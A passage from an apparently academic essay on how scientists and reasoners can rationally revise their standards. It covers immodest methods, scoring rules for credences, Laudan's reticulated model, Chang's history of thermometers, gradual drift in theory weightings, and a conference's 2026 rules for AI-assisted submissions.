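Lewis also applied the test to a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had described. Each method adds λ imaginary cases to the real sample and spreads them evenly over the possible kinds. If the kinds are black and not black, and λ is 2, then seeing one black raven gives a credence of (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two thirds, that the next raven will be black. If λ is 0, the credence is 1. By the measure of accuracy that Lewis took from Carnap, exactly one of these methods is immodest on any given evidence, and after a single raven it is the one with λ at 0. Anyone who chose by this test would be certain about the next raven after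 seeing only one. Lewis thought this absurd, but he blamed the measure of accuracy and kept the requirement of immodesty. Critics soon replied that his calculation included errors in circumstances that the evidence had already ruled out, and that every method in the family is immodest once those errors are omitted. In that case, the test can't help anyone choose among the methods.

Elga (2010) argues in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* that a method which recommends a competitor gives contradictory advice. Suppose method M recommends adopting belief X after seeing lightning and then a rainbow, while method N recommends adopting an incompatible belief, Y. If M also recommends switching to N after seeing lightning, then someone who follows M and sees lightning and then a rainbow is advised to adopt both X and Y. Elga concludes that a consistent method must be dogmatic about its own correctness.

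His argument covers only fundamental methods, those that no other method governs. A scientist's weighting of accuracy and scope might not be fundamental. If she holds it because a deeper rule supports it, that rule can also give her reason to replace it. Most apparent exceptions to immodesty work this way.

### Two ways to measure error

Whether a credence recommends itself depends on how its holder measures error. Suppose a scientist has a credence of 0.7 that a theory will pass its next test, and she considers changing it to some other number, x. The Brier score, a common measure, squares the distance between a credence and the truth. The penalty for x is then (1 − x)² if the theory passes and x² if it fails. By her present credence, the expected penalty is:

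0.7(1 − x)² + 0.3x² = (x − 0.7)² + 0.21

The right-hand side is smallest when x is 0.7, because the squared term is then zero. The absolute-error score uses the distance without squaring it, so the expected penalty is 0.7(1 − x) + 0.3x, or 0.7 − 0.4x, which keeps falling as x rises.

| Credence adopted | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
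| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The scientist should keep her credence at 0.7 if she wants to minimise her expected squared error. If she wants to minimise her expected absolute error, she should move to 1 and become certain that the theory will pass, although she has learned nothing new about it. Her standard, a credence of 0.7 combined with a wish to minimise absolute error, therefore undermines itself.

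With squared error, the same is true for any starting credence. Someone with credence p expects a penalty of (x − p)² + p(1 − p) from adopting x, which is lowest when x equals p. A colleague whose credence is 0.9 expects a penalty of 0.09 if he keeps it and 0.13 if he adopts hers. His 0.09 is well below the 0.21 that she expects for herself, but this is no evidence in his favour, because anyone who is confident expects a small penalty, whether or not the confidence is justified.

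Absolute error has another odd consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* considers three hypotheses, exactly one of which must be true. Someone who gives each a credence of one third has a total absolute error of 4/3, whichever is true. Someone who gives each a credence of 0 has a lower total, 1, despite being certain that all three are false. With squared error, the first person has the lower total, 2/3 compared with 1.

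### Does rationality require immodesty?

Philosophers call a measure of error strictly proper if anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability expects those credences to score better by it than any alternative. The Brier score is strictly proper, but absolute error is not. The claim that rational people must use strictly proper measures needs an argument. Pérez Carballo explains in *Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory* that philosophers usually start from the premise that any set of credences that obeys the laws of probability can sometimes be rational.

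The philosopher James M. Joyce supports that claim by appealing to known chances. If someone learns only that a coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, then 0.7 is clearly the right credence for heads. A measure on which she should move to 1 must therefore be wrong. This is convincing for coins, but there may be no such thing as the chance of a claim in ethics or mathematics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, add that past events now have a chance of 0 or 1, so knowing the chances could never justify a credence of 0.7 that some past event took place.

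Blackwell and Drucker accept a weaker requirement, that a person should not hold credences and a measure of error that together imply other credences would do better. Someone with a credence of 0.7 who cares about absolute error can meet this requirement equally well by changing her credence or by changing how she values accuracy.

Blackwell and Drucker also describe a case where someone seems right to abandon credences that recommend themselves. Suppose a scientist's own rule for learning from evidence would have taken her to 0.7, but she slipped and ended up at 0.9. Calculated from her credence of 0.9, the expected squared error is 0.09 if she stays and 0.13 if she moves to 0.7. When she discovers the slip, she should obviously move. One can reply that the discovery is new evidence and she is responding to it in the usual way. Blackwell and Drucker answer that this works only if she already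 had a view about what to believe after such a slip, and she may never have thought about it. Their case shows that a lower expected penalty doesn't justify keeping a mistaken credence, but it doesn't help with a disputed standard, because she has accepted the rule that corrects her all along.

*On overrating oneself... and knowing it* (Elga, 2003) raises a similar problem for ordinary people. It reviews psychological studies in which most people overrate themselves as drivers, leaders and friends. In one survey, 94% of college professors said their work was above average. Some of this comes from people weighting the criteria differently. A cautious driver thinks good driving means safety, while a fast one thinks it means decisiveness, so both can consider themselves excellent. But people also overestimate how quickly they will recover from illness, where the criterion is fixed.

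Elga thinks people who learn about these studies should lower their opinion of themselves, just as a pilot who learns that altimeters tend to read too high should lower his estimate of his altitude. People rarely do this. In one experiment, subjects who had been told about the bias agreed that other people had it, but insisted that their self-ratings were accurate or even too modest. Elga admits that he corrects his opinion of himself when he thinks about the evidence, but that the correction disappears when he goes back to ordinary life.

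Someone like this has good reason to expect that correcting her everyday opinions would make them more accurate. Elga doesn't discuss Lewis's requirement here, but his account suggests a way to reconcile the two. The opinions a person has when she reflects can meet the requirement even though her everyday opinions don't.

Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish an unreliable faculty, which doesn't track the truth very well, from an anti-reliable one, which tends to be wrong. They prove limits on how far a person can reasonably think herself mistaken about a subject. Intuitively, someone who becomes convinced that her opinions on a subject are mostly false should give them up, and then they are no longer her opinions. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, replies that these limits are too strict for real people, and describes cases in which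 thinking of oneself as an anti-expert makes a person more rational. If he is right, people with limited control over their beliefs can sometimes do well to depart from the ideal of immodesty.

### Cheaper rules and better records

Lewis compares methods only by their accuracy, but applying a method also takes time and effort. Sunstein (2023), in *Second-Order Decisions*, describes how people and institutions adopt rules and presumptions to avoid weighing pros and cons in every case and to make fewer mistakes. Suppose scoring theories for scope takes a scientist effort equivalent to losing 0.5 points per choice. If she ranked theories by accuracy alone, she would choose the wrong one in a tenth of cases and lose one point each time, an average loss of 0.1 points per choice. By her old standard, the simpler rule is better by 0.4 points per choice. Adopting it changes her procedure but not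 her standard, because she still measures losses by the old weights and would drop the rule if its mistakes led to large enough losses.

A rival may also have a better record on an aim that both sides share. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 90% chance on each of 100 days, and it rains on 70 of them. Her average squared error is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81, or 0.25. A rival who said 70% on the same days averages 0.21. The forecaster had expected to average 0.09, so the record counts against her rule by the measure she already uses. If she learns from it and moves to 70% on similar days, she will again expect no rival to do better, but she will now have some evidence for that expectation. Lewis's definition allows for this, because whether a method is immodest depends on the evidence so far.

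A track record helps only where people can agree on what happened. Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, points out that such evidence is much easier to get for weather forecasters than for metaphysicians. Even when people agree on the outcomes, they have to decide how to score them. Goldman (2010), in *Epistemic Relativism and Reasonable Disagreement*, considers the proposal that one set of norms for belief is better than another if following it would produce a higher proportion of true beliefs. This test favours caution. Suppose cautious Jane forms 10 beliefs, of which 9 are true, and her bolder sister Elizabeth forms 20, of which 16 are true. Jane has the higher proportion, 90% against 80%, but Elizabeth has seven more true beliefs. If each true belief earns a point and each false one loses a point, Elizabeth wins 12 to 8. If each false one loses four points,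 Jane wins 5 to 0. Their records can't settle which sister has the better norms, because they disagree about how much an error should count.

McMullin's proposal to check values against the record of past theories has the same limit. It can guide a scientist who values scope as a means to accuracy, but someone who values scope for its own sake still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for it.

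### Being unsure of one's own standard

A scientist might also doubt her own weighting. Theory P was worth 6.8 by the old standard and 5.2 by the new one, and theory Q was worth 6.2 and 7.8. Suppose she has a credence of 0.6 that the old standard is right and 0.4 that the new one is. She can then treat the two standards like two possible states of the world and take the expected value of each theory:

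P: 0.6 × 6.8 + 0.4 × 5.2 = 6.16

Q: 0.6 × 6.2 + 0.4 × 7.8 = 6.84

She should choose Q, although she thinks the standard that favours P is more likely to be right. Any credence above 0.1875 in the new standard would be enough to justify that choice.

This result is weaker than it looks, because her doubt leads her to a compromise between the two standards rather than to the new standard as a whole. Averaging the two gives the same totals as weighting accuracy at 0.54 and scope at 0.46. If Q scored only 7 for scope, this compromise would favour P by 6.16 to 5.92, while the new standard would still favour Q by 6.4 to 5.2. She would therefore have a reason to reject some of the choices that the new standard recommends.

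The calculation also assumes a common scale, which neither standard provides. If we multiply the old standard's totals by ten, the averages become 42.88 for P and 40.32 for Q. P has the higher average whenever the multiplier is above about 2.9.

Philosophers face this difficulty when they discuss how someone should act when unsure which moral theory is correct. Makins (2025) objects that many proposals take their values entirely from the theories and ignore the agent's own preferences, which he thinks causes several stubborn problems. On a view that counts her preferences, the scientist could set the exchange rate herself by deciding how large a loss by one standard she would accept for a given gain by the other. That would make the calculation possible, but it would rely on the preferences she has before the change, and a colleague who prefers the new standard might set a different rate.

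The credences of 0.6 and 0.4 make sense only if there is a fact about which weighting is right. If the weights are means to true theories, there could be such a fact, and track records would be some evidence about it. If they express what a scientist cares about most, it is unclear what she is 60% sure of. She also needs a standard for judging how likely each weighting is to be right, and then a way to judge how confident to be in that standard. In Elga's terms, her weighting is then not fundamental, because a further method governs it. Elga argues that a fundamental method can't tell its holder to doubt that method. If it did, she would start responding differently to later evidence, and would in effect be following a competing method.

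One can resist this conclusion by distinguishing between following a standard and believing that it is correct. Some philosophers think that people should revise their beliefs when equally competent thinkers disagree with them. As Christensen (2013) describes this view in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, disagreement can require this even of a rational person who assessed the evidence correctly. Since competent philosophers reject the view, its supporters seem required to doubt it too. They might still follow it while suspending judgement on whether it is true, much as someone can keep a promise without being sure why promises bind. This avoids the contradiction, but they would be following a standard they can't fully endorse.

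### Choosing an attitude to risk

Lewis's argument assumes that people should choose the method with the best expected accuracy. As Blackwell and Drucker note, someone who uses a different decision rule has no reason to accept that assumption. She might care most about avoiding the worst outcome. If she had to pick a credence before seeing any evidence, she would then pick 0.5, because its squared-error penalty can't exceed 0.25 and any other credence risks a larger one. Someone who cared only about the best possible outcome would pick 0 or 1, because either might incur no penalty.

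In a 2021 book, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argued that differences like this can be rational. According to Schwarz's *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality*, the book defends the idea, inspired by William James, that people can rationally start with different credences because they have different attitudes to the risk of error. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* explains that Pettigrew puts these attitudes in the decision rule, not in the measure of error. Schwarz prefers to let them determine the measure of error. He thinks that someone who really hates being wrong should feel uneasy about giving a sceptical scenario a credence of only 0.01. By her own measure of error, a higher credence would be better, so that measure can't be proper.

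A person who uses their attitude to risk to choose between attitudes may end up choosing the one they already have. In the example of a single credence, where lower scores are better, the cautious person compares the worst outcomes, which are 0.25 for caution and 1 for boldness, and chooses caution. The bold person compares the best outcomes, which are 0.25 for caution and 0 for boldness, and chooses boldness, so neither has given the other a reason to change.

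When someone has several decisions to make, a decision rule can recommend against using it for each one separately. *On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew 2023) discusses Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Suppose someone can first choose between 1 point for certain and a bet that pays 3 if it rains tomorrow and 0 otherwise. She can then choose between another certain point and a bet that pays 3 if it doesn't rain and 0 otherwise. If she applies Maximin to each choice separately, she takes the certain point both times and gets 2 points. If she uses it to choose a plan for both decisions, she takes both bets and gets 3 points whatever the weather.

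Pettigrew doesn't think one awkward pair of choices is enough to reject a rule, since the rule might do well elsewhere. But we need a decision theory to weigh its performance across all the decisions a person might face, and he proposes using the theory we are assessing. He argues that a theory that fails this test can't be correct, because using the correct theory of rational choice could not be irrational for someone able to apply it. As with the crystal ball, passing is weak support, since a theory that permits every option also permits its own use.

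In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) find that theories that allow for risk aversion fail to recommend themselves under some kinds of uncertainty about which decisions lie ahead, while standard expected utility theory always recommends itself. A risk-averse person may therefore have a reason, by her own standard, to decide in some other way. Whether she does depends on which decisions she expects to face, so she can work this out before changing how she decides.

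## Can standards be revised one part at a time?

Lewis's test applies to a whole method of learning from evidence, but scientists usually change less than that. They drop a theory and keep their methods, or adopt a new method to pursue an old aim. They can then use the parts they keep to judge the part they change. The philosopher Larry Laudan based his reply to Kuhn on this point in *Science and Values* (1984).

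### Laudan's reply to Kuhn

Laudan divides scientists' commitments into theories, methods and aims. He replaced the hierarchical model, in which nothing could settle disputes about aims, with a "reticulated", or net-like, model in which each of the three can provide reasons for or against the others. Sankey (1996) explains in *Normative naturalism and the challenge of relativism* that a factual discovery can then count against a method, and that theories and methods can show that an aim is unachievable. Laudan thought that scientists seldom change all three at once, so they normally have something fixed to argue from, whereas Kuhn had held that criteria usually shift along with the paradigm.

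Laudan reads every method as advice of the form "if you want this, do that", so facts can count against a method by showing that the means does not lead to the end. Karl Popper's rule against ad hoc hypotheses, for example, becomes "if you want very risky theories, avoid ad hoc hypotheses". Suppose doctors test a drug by giving it to patients and counting how many recover. They then learn that patients often feel better after taking an inert pill they believe to be medicine. They now have a reason to give some patients the drug and others an inert pill, without telling them which. Their aim is still to find out whether the drug works, but they know that counting recoveries alone is a bad way to do it.

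Gerald Doppelt's *Scientific Revolutions* (2006) describes one of Laudan's own cases, from the physics of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Newton's followers accepted only generalisations from observation. They credited this rule with his success, and it ruled out theories about things nobody could observe. But investigators also wanted to explain electricity, magnetism, light and chemical reactions, and the most successful explanations, by George Lesage, David Hartley and others, involved an invisible ether. Lesage defended a wider rule, the method of hypothesis, which allows scientists to propose an unobservable cause and test its consequences. The ether theorists kept Newton's physics and still accepted generalisation as one route to knowledge. But they had a reason to stop treating it as the only one, because they wanted to explain these phenomena and their ether theories did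 so.

Scientists later rejected the ether theories but did not go back to the narrow rule. They adopted stricter forms of the method of hypothesis, such as William Whewell's, which required a hypothesis to also explain kinds of facts it was not designed for. Because the theories that first gave scientists a reason to accept the method were false, its later defenders had to rely on how well it worked elsewhere.

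Laudan judges aims mainly by whether anyone could achieve them. His most controversial example is truth. He argues that even if scientists found a true theory, they could not know that they had, since many theories that once predicted well turned out to be false. He concludes that science should give up truth as an aim. In *Relativism, Naturalism and Reticulation* (1987), he adds that this would be no loss, because people can't lose what they never had. Bassani (2025) discusses that paper in *"Relativism, naturalism and reticulation" (1987) e os elementos desta análise*.

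Freedman (2006), in *Normative Naturalism and Epistemic Relativism*, objects that we do not think people irrational for pursuing world peace, or for trying never to fight with their mothers, even if they are bound to fall short. If an aim is worthwhile enough, it can make sense to work towards it anyway. Laudan could answer that we can see whether there are fewer wars, but not whether our theories are getting closer to the truth. But his test can only eliminate aims, which is a more serious limit for anyone choosing between weightings. Scientists can achieve both accuracy and scope to some degree, so the test gives no reason to prefer a weight of 0.7 on accuracy to one of 0.3.

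### Does relativism return?

Doppelt (1986) argued in *Relativism and the reticulational model of scientific rationality* that Laudan had not escaped relativism. According to Bassani, Doppelt objected that the model depends on a standard of rationality that Laudan never spells out. If that standard is coherence among theories, methods and aims, it may not determine which of them should change.

In the dispute over ether theories, the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid kept the Newtonian rule and concluded that the theories were not genuine knowledge, while Lesage kept the theories and concluded that the rule was too narrow. Both removed the conflict between the rule and the theories, so coherence alone cannot determine who was right. The choice between them depends on how much one values the good explanations Reid gave up compared with the protection against idle speculation that Lesage gave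 up.

Laudan replied that he had never claimed every such dispute has a rational solution. He had argued against philosophers who said none does, and he suspected that some past changes in the aims and methods of science were unjustified. He saw no reason to call this position moderate relativism rather than moderate rationalism. He also pointed out that some criteria, such as logical consistency, are clear enough for both sides to apply in the same way.

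This is a fair defence of Laudan's claim, but it doesn't rule out that Reid and Lesage had equally good cases. It is also less helpful to someone facing a decision than to a historian, because she needs to know whether her own dispute can be settled. That depends on whether the two sides share something relevant to it.

The philosopher John Worrall thought that old and new standards must share some permanent principles of method. Without these, he argued, we could say only that science has progressed by the standards we happen to have now. Laudan answered that permanent principles need a justification too, and proposed a rule that he thought philosophers of science of every school already accepted. The rule is that if one method has consistently achieved an aim and its rival has not, we should expect the same in future. Sankey admits that a sceptic can ask for a justification of this rule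 too, but argues that without some such assumption nobody could learn from experience.

The rule would help doctors choose between two ways of testing drugs, because both are meant to serve the same end. It could not help Reid and Lesage decide how much explanation is worth a greater risk of error. Freedman adds that Laudan's test for aims is itself a norm that a scientific community might come to reject. She accepts the relativism that follows and thinks it fairly harmless, since people within a tradition can still tell good reasons for a change from bad ones. They lose only a way to rank traditions whose norms conflict. But a scientist would need that ranking to decide whether to leave one tradition for another, though a philosopher describing the traditions may not miss it.

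### How thermometers came to correct the senses

The history of the thermometer, told in Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004), is a more successful case of gradual change because people used their existing standard, touch, to build the instrument that later corrected it. The earliest instruments, which Chang calls thermoscopes, had no numerical scale and showed only whether one thing was warmer than another. Investigators had reason to trust them because they generally agreed with touch, rising in things that felt hot and falling in things that felt cold.

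Investigators could then use the instruments to find mistakes in what they felt. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then puts both into the same lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope gives one reading. Investigators had come to trust the instrument because it agreed with touch, but believing it over touch is not arbitrary here. The same water feels different to each hand, so even someone who relies entirely on touch can see that touch has gone wrong. She can accept the correction and still trust her hands to tell ice from boiling water.

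Adding numbers to thermometers created a harder problem. Makers marked 0 where water freezes and 100 where it boils, then divided the space between into equal parts. Figures from Chang's book, included in lecture notes from NYU, show that thermometers filled with different liquids agreed at 0 and 100 but not in between.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
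| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

At most one of these liquids can expand evenly as the temperature rises. To find out which, we would have to compare each liquid's expansion with the true temperature, but measuring the true temperature already requires a reliable thermometer. Touch is too imprecise to help, since nobody can feel whether a bath is at 44 or 50 degrees.

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers without needing to know the true temperature, by checking whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that if temperature is a measurable quantity, one situation can't have several temperatures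 just because the instruments differ. Supporters of either type could accept this principle, so Regnault could use it against mercury without assuming that air was right.

The process was not circular, because at each stage the new instruments could have failed. Thermoscope readings might not have matched what people felt by touch, and Regnault might have found that air thermometers disagreed as badly as mercury ones. A new standard judged by its own criteria runs no such risk. The essay *on inventing temperature and the realness of properties* finds the same reasoning in Chang's account of extreme temperatures. In a pottery kiln, where ordinary thermometers break, investigators have to devise several different methods and trust those that agree.

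Agreement among thermometers still doesn't prove that they are right, since a box of broken ones, all stuck at 20 degrees, would pass Regnault's test. We reject them because they don't respond when we move them from ice to hot water. We can feel that difference, so we still rely partly on the oldest standard, sensation. Regnault also could not test every way in which air thermometers might vary, and had to judge when he had tested enough. Chang accepts this, and says on The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'* that scientists do not begin from firm foundations: "We start from where we stand."

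Many philosophers have concluded that measurements justified in this way do not give us knowledge of facts independent of human interests. *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (2022) argues that successful measurement does give us some such knowledge, because the structure of the world limits which procedures will work.

### New rules for a computer science conference

The ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing, or STOC, changed its methods in 2026 and kept its aims. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, conferences in this field select the best papers and give researchers a place to learn about new developments. Reviewers used to serve both aims by judging the written paper, since anyone who had solved an important problem could normally explain the solution. But people can now use AI to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them or knowing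 why they matter. The committee feared a flood of submissions, many of them mediocre, and talks by speakers who couldn't answer basic questions.

For the 2027 STOC conference, nobody may be an author of more than five submissions. Authors must give their names, and the organisers publish every submission. Authors and reviewers may both use AI but must say how. Each submission also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. Reviewers need not watch it, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow them to reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits.

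The committee calls the rules experiments and plans to keep the ones that work. It can judge them by its existing aims, for example by checking whether speakers in June 2027 can answer questions about their papers. The early submission figures are hard to interpret. The previous two conferences each received about 800 submissions, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list contains 1,665. That is above the expected range despite the limit of five, but nobody knows how many there would have been without the limit.

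Critics also appeal to the aims of the rules. Gasarch (2026), in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, asks why authors must disclose their use of AI if the answer won't affect whether STOC accepts the paper. Lance Fortnow, in *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026), supports the video as a check that at least one author understands the work, but worries that it will put non-native English speakers at a disadvantage. He also notes that AI could produce a fake video of an author, though for now that would be too expensive. The video rule, like the old reliance on written papers, therefore depends on a fact about AI that may change.

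However, the change also affects how the committee weighs its two aims. Under the old rules, it rarely had to choose between them, because the people who solved important problems could explain their solutions. Suppose someone now submits a correct proof of a famous conjecture but can't explain it. The paper is among the best submitted, but the talk would be of little use to the audience. A reviewer who rejects the paper gives the second aim, usefulness to the audience, more weight than the first.

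The organisers of FOCS, another leading conference in the field, have opened its aims to discussion. In *FOCS community survey*, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio ask researchers which of the conference's traditional goals should remain priorities, and whether it should give more weight to new questions and definitions and less to solving major open problems. The answers will show what researchers want now, but counting them can't show that a researcher who wants something different is wrong.

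### Forty small steps

In a passage that Bassani quotes, Doppelt explains that in Laudan's picture of gradual change, even a complete transformation of a science is rational if the steps that led to it were. The example of theories P and Q shows that this claim depends on what a step must do to count as rational.

Suppose the scientist who gives accuracy a weight of 0.70 lowers it to 0.30 in forty steps of 0.01. Before each step, she works out which theory she would choose with the new weight. She accepts the step if, by her current weight, that theory scores less than 0.05 below the one she would choose now.

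With a weight of w on accuracy, P is worth 4 + 4w and Q is worth 9 − 4w. Until she reaches 0.63, she still chooses P after each step, so she loses nothing. At 0.63, P is worth 6.52 and Q is worth 6.48. At 0.62 she would choose Q, so the step from 0.63 to 0.62 is a loss of 0.04. After that she always chooses Q, so she loses nothing in the remaining steps.

| Change in weight on accuracy | Change in choice | Cost by the weight then in force | Total loss by the starting weight |
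|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.69 | P to P | 0 | 0 |
| 0.63 to 0.62 | P to Q | 0.04 | 0.6 |
| 0.62 to 0.61 | Q to Q | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.31 to 0.30 | Q to Q | 0 | 0.6 |

Every step passes, yet judged by the starting weight, she has exchanged a theory worth 6.8 for one worth 6.2. Adding up the losses would not alert her, because they total only 0.04. A limit of 0.03 would stop her at a weight of 0.63, but she could get round it by changing the weight in steps of 0.001, since no step would then lose more than 0.008.

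The opposite change would also pass her test. A colleague who started at 0.30 could move to 0.70 in the same way, again with a loss of 0.04, and would end up with P, which is worth 2.6 less than Q by his starting weight. Since both changes pass, passing the test is no evidence of improvement.

Laudan could reply that neither of them had a reason for any of these steps. The doctors changed their method because they had learned something about patients, whereas the scientist only checks that each change does little harm. If she required each step to improve her choice, judged by the weight she was using at the time, she would never take the first one. This requirement would keep her from drifting, but it would also rule out any new weighting her present weights did not already favour.

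She could instead record the starting weight and compare each proposed step with that as well. The step from 0.63 to 0.62 would then show a loss of 0.6, and she would have to decide openly whether to accept it. She should use the latest information about the theories in this comparison, so that she isn't penalized for learning, for instance, that Q is more accurate than she had thought.

What she can learn from the comparison depends on which theories she tries. With only P and Q, the loss is 0.6 at a weight of 0.62 and still 0.6 at 0.30, despite the 32 steps between them. Suppose she adds a theory R, which scores 3 for accuracy and 10 for scope. She would switch from Q to R when the weight moves from 0.34 to 0.33, a loss of 0.02 when judged by the weight of 0.34. By the starting weight, R is worth only 5.1, which is 1.7 less than P.

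She cannot learn from the comparison whether the starting weight was right. If 0.30 is the better weight, she will see an improvement as a loss of 0.6, just as she would have if someone had proposed the whole change at once. People who judged temperature by touch could discover that touch was unreliable, because the same water felt different to each hand. A scientist who applies a weight of 0.70 to P and Q will get the same answer every time, so repeating the comparison won't reveal an error in the weight.

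## Can a wholesale change of standards be justified only afterwards?

Laudan thought that scientists seldom change their theories, methods and aims all at once, so they can usually judge one part of a change by the parts they keep. A wholesale change might leave them nothing to judge by, and then only people who had already made the change could endorse it. The philosophers Bas van Fraassen, Michael Friedman and Alasdair MacIntyre accept that wholesale changes happen but deny that they have to be irrational. They disagree about how much of the justification is available beforehand.

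### Absurd before and sensible afterwards

In *The Empirical Stance* (2002), van Fraassen argues that a scientific revolution looks different before and after it happens. He explains in his *Précis* of the book that people who have adopted the new view can make sense of the old one and approve of the change. To people who hold the old view, the new one is absurd, and moving to it is possible but "incapable of justification".

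Kusch, in *Stances, Voluntarism, Relativism*, reports van Fraassen's example of mass. Newton's followers thought it absurd that a body's mass could change with its speed, because they did not realise, and had no reason to notice, that they were using one word for several quantities. After Einstein, physicists could say that one of these quantities, proper mass, stays the same at every speed while another increases.

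Whether expected utility favors adopting a new theory depends on the credences used to calculate it. Suppose a physicist has a credence of 0.001 that a new theory is true. Adopting it would be worth 100 to her if it is true and −10 if it is false, and keeping the old theory is worth 0. The expected utility of adopting it is 0.001 × 100 − 0.999 × 10, or about −9.9, so she should keep the old theory. A colleague who has already converted has a credence of 0.9. With the same utilities, his result is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10, or 89, which favors the new theory. Van Fraassen objects to justifying a change of standards this way because the calculation needs the probabilities and values people had before the change, which are "precisely the embattled factors". L. A. Paul raises a related problem about personal choices.

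Van Fraassen responds by loosening the requirements for rational belief. He counts a belief as rational as long as reason does not compel us to reject it, whereas a strict conception requires that reason compel us to hold it. Kindi (2011), in *The Challenge of Scientific Revolutions*, notes that van Fraassen calls the strict conception Prussian and his own English. According to Kusch, the remaining rules are mainly those of logic and probability, along with a ban on reasoning in ways that defeat one's own goals. They do not settle how to balance believing truths against avoiding errors, so both Elizabeth's boldness and Jane's caution are rational.

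Even these few rules may be open to dispute. Kusch points out that the logician Graham Priest treats consistency as one value among several, to be weighed against simplicity and explanatory power. If Priest is right, the two sides in a revolution could rationally disagree about how much a contradiction matters.

Even if a wholesale change of standards is permitted, that does not explain how anyone comes to make one. Van Fraassen admits that someone committed to a policy for forming beliefs seems to break that commitment if she changes what defines the policy. To explain how people make such a change, he uses Jean-Paul Sartre's 1939 account of emotion. Sartre thought that when people cannot change an unbearable situation by acting on it, emotion changes how they see it.

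Van Fraassen uses the example of Franz Kafka's *Metamorphosis*, in which Gregor Samsa wakes up as a giant insect. His family cannot live normally while they think of the insect as Gregor. Then his sister breaks down, and they come to see it as only an insect, which lets them go on with their lives. Van Fraassen thinks something like the sister's emotion lets scientists take seriously a theory they had found absurd. Kusch says the family now sees its situation more correctly, at least in retrospect. But the Samsas badly needed to see the insect that way, so their later approval is weak evidence that they were right.

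Kusch adds that the family can keep its rule of protecting its members, because it no longer counts the insect as one of them. Van Fraassen thinks that scientists also keep old rules and reinterpret them. Defenders of an established theory say that it follows the rule of relying on experience alone, while critics say that it breaks this rule. Newton's critics, for example, said that experience did not support his absolute space and time. A defender of Newton could examine this charge without first accepting a new theory.

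### Explaining the old theory's success

Van Fraassen does not accept a new theory as a rightful successor merely because its converts approve of it. It must also be able to explain how the old theory could have been as successful as it was, despite being false. Relativity can do this for Newton's mechanics. For Newton, a body with mass m and speed v has momentum mv. In Einstein's theory its momentum is

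mv / √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. For a bullet travelling at one kilometre a second, the two figures differ by about six parts in a trillion, which nobody in Newton's time could have measured. At half the speed of light, Einstein's figure is 15% higher than Newton's, and at nine tenths it is 2.3 times as high.

A physicist who thought relativity absurd could still do this calculation and learn that the new theory preserved the old results for ordinary speeds. Kuhn objected that the resulting equations are not really Newton's laws, because their terms now refer to different things. Friedman (2002), in *Kant, Kuhn, And The Rationality Of Science*, agrees that they become Newton's laws only on an interpretation that was impossible before Einstein. But he points out that the mathematical agreement does not depend on that interpretation, so both sides can check it.

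The requirement is harder to apply when a new theory gives up something the old one explained. For example, the phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble each other, but Lavoisier's theory did not. His supporters could say that the old explanation had never been a real success, but a defender of phlogiston had no reason to agree.

A change of weighting meets the requirement too easily. The scientist who lowers her weight on accuracy from 0.7 to 0.3 can say that she used to prefer theory P because she cared too much about accuracy. A colleague who makes the opposite change can say that he used to prefer Q because he cared too little about it. Each explanation fits all of that person's earlier choices, so neither is evidence that the change was an improvement.

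### Does emotion give scientists a reason?

Kindi argues that van Fraassen explains how scientists change their minds without showing that they are justified in doing so. If they simply give way to a feeling, the feeling causes the change but is not a reason for it. Sartre called emotional behaviour irrational and compared it to magic, but van Fraassen wants to use Sartre's account of emotion without the implication of irrationality.

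Kindi does not think the permissive conception of rationality helps. It would have permitted many other changes too, and Kuhn's critics wanted to know why scientists were right to make this one. Even a permissive test requires some coherence among a person's beliefs, and people who find a theory unintelligible cannot tell whether it coheres with anything, so they could apply the test only after the change.

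Van Fraassen could reply that he never promised that a change of standards could be justified beforehand. But then his appeal to emotion doesn't help us tell good changes from bad ones, since the same kind of emotion could lead a community from a better theory to a worse one.

Jones (2009), in *Being moved by a way the world is not*, raises the similar problem that van Fraassen gives scientists no way to explain why they should trust a change of view that came from emotion. The repair he suggests starts from William Everson's poem "A Canticle to the Waterbirds", which portrays the birds of the Pacific Northwest as part of God's creation. Jones, an atheist, believes this portrayal is false, but it moves him deeply. He argues that his response reveals a positive judgment of the portrayal, and so shows that he thinks he has reason to take it seriously. In the same way, scientists who feel drawn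 to a theory they think false may have a reason to explore it. Jones expects this to matter mainly in the early stages of a revolution. It could hardly settle the later ones, because someone can be moved by several portrayals that contradict each other.

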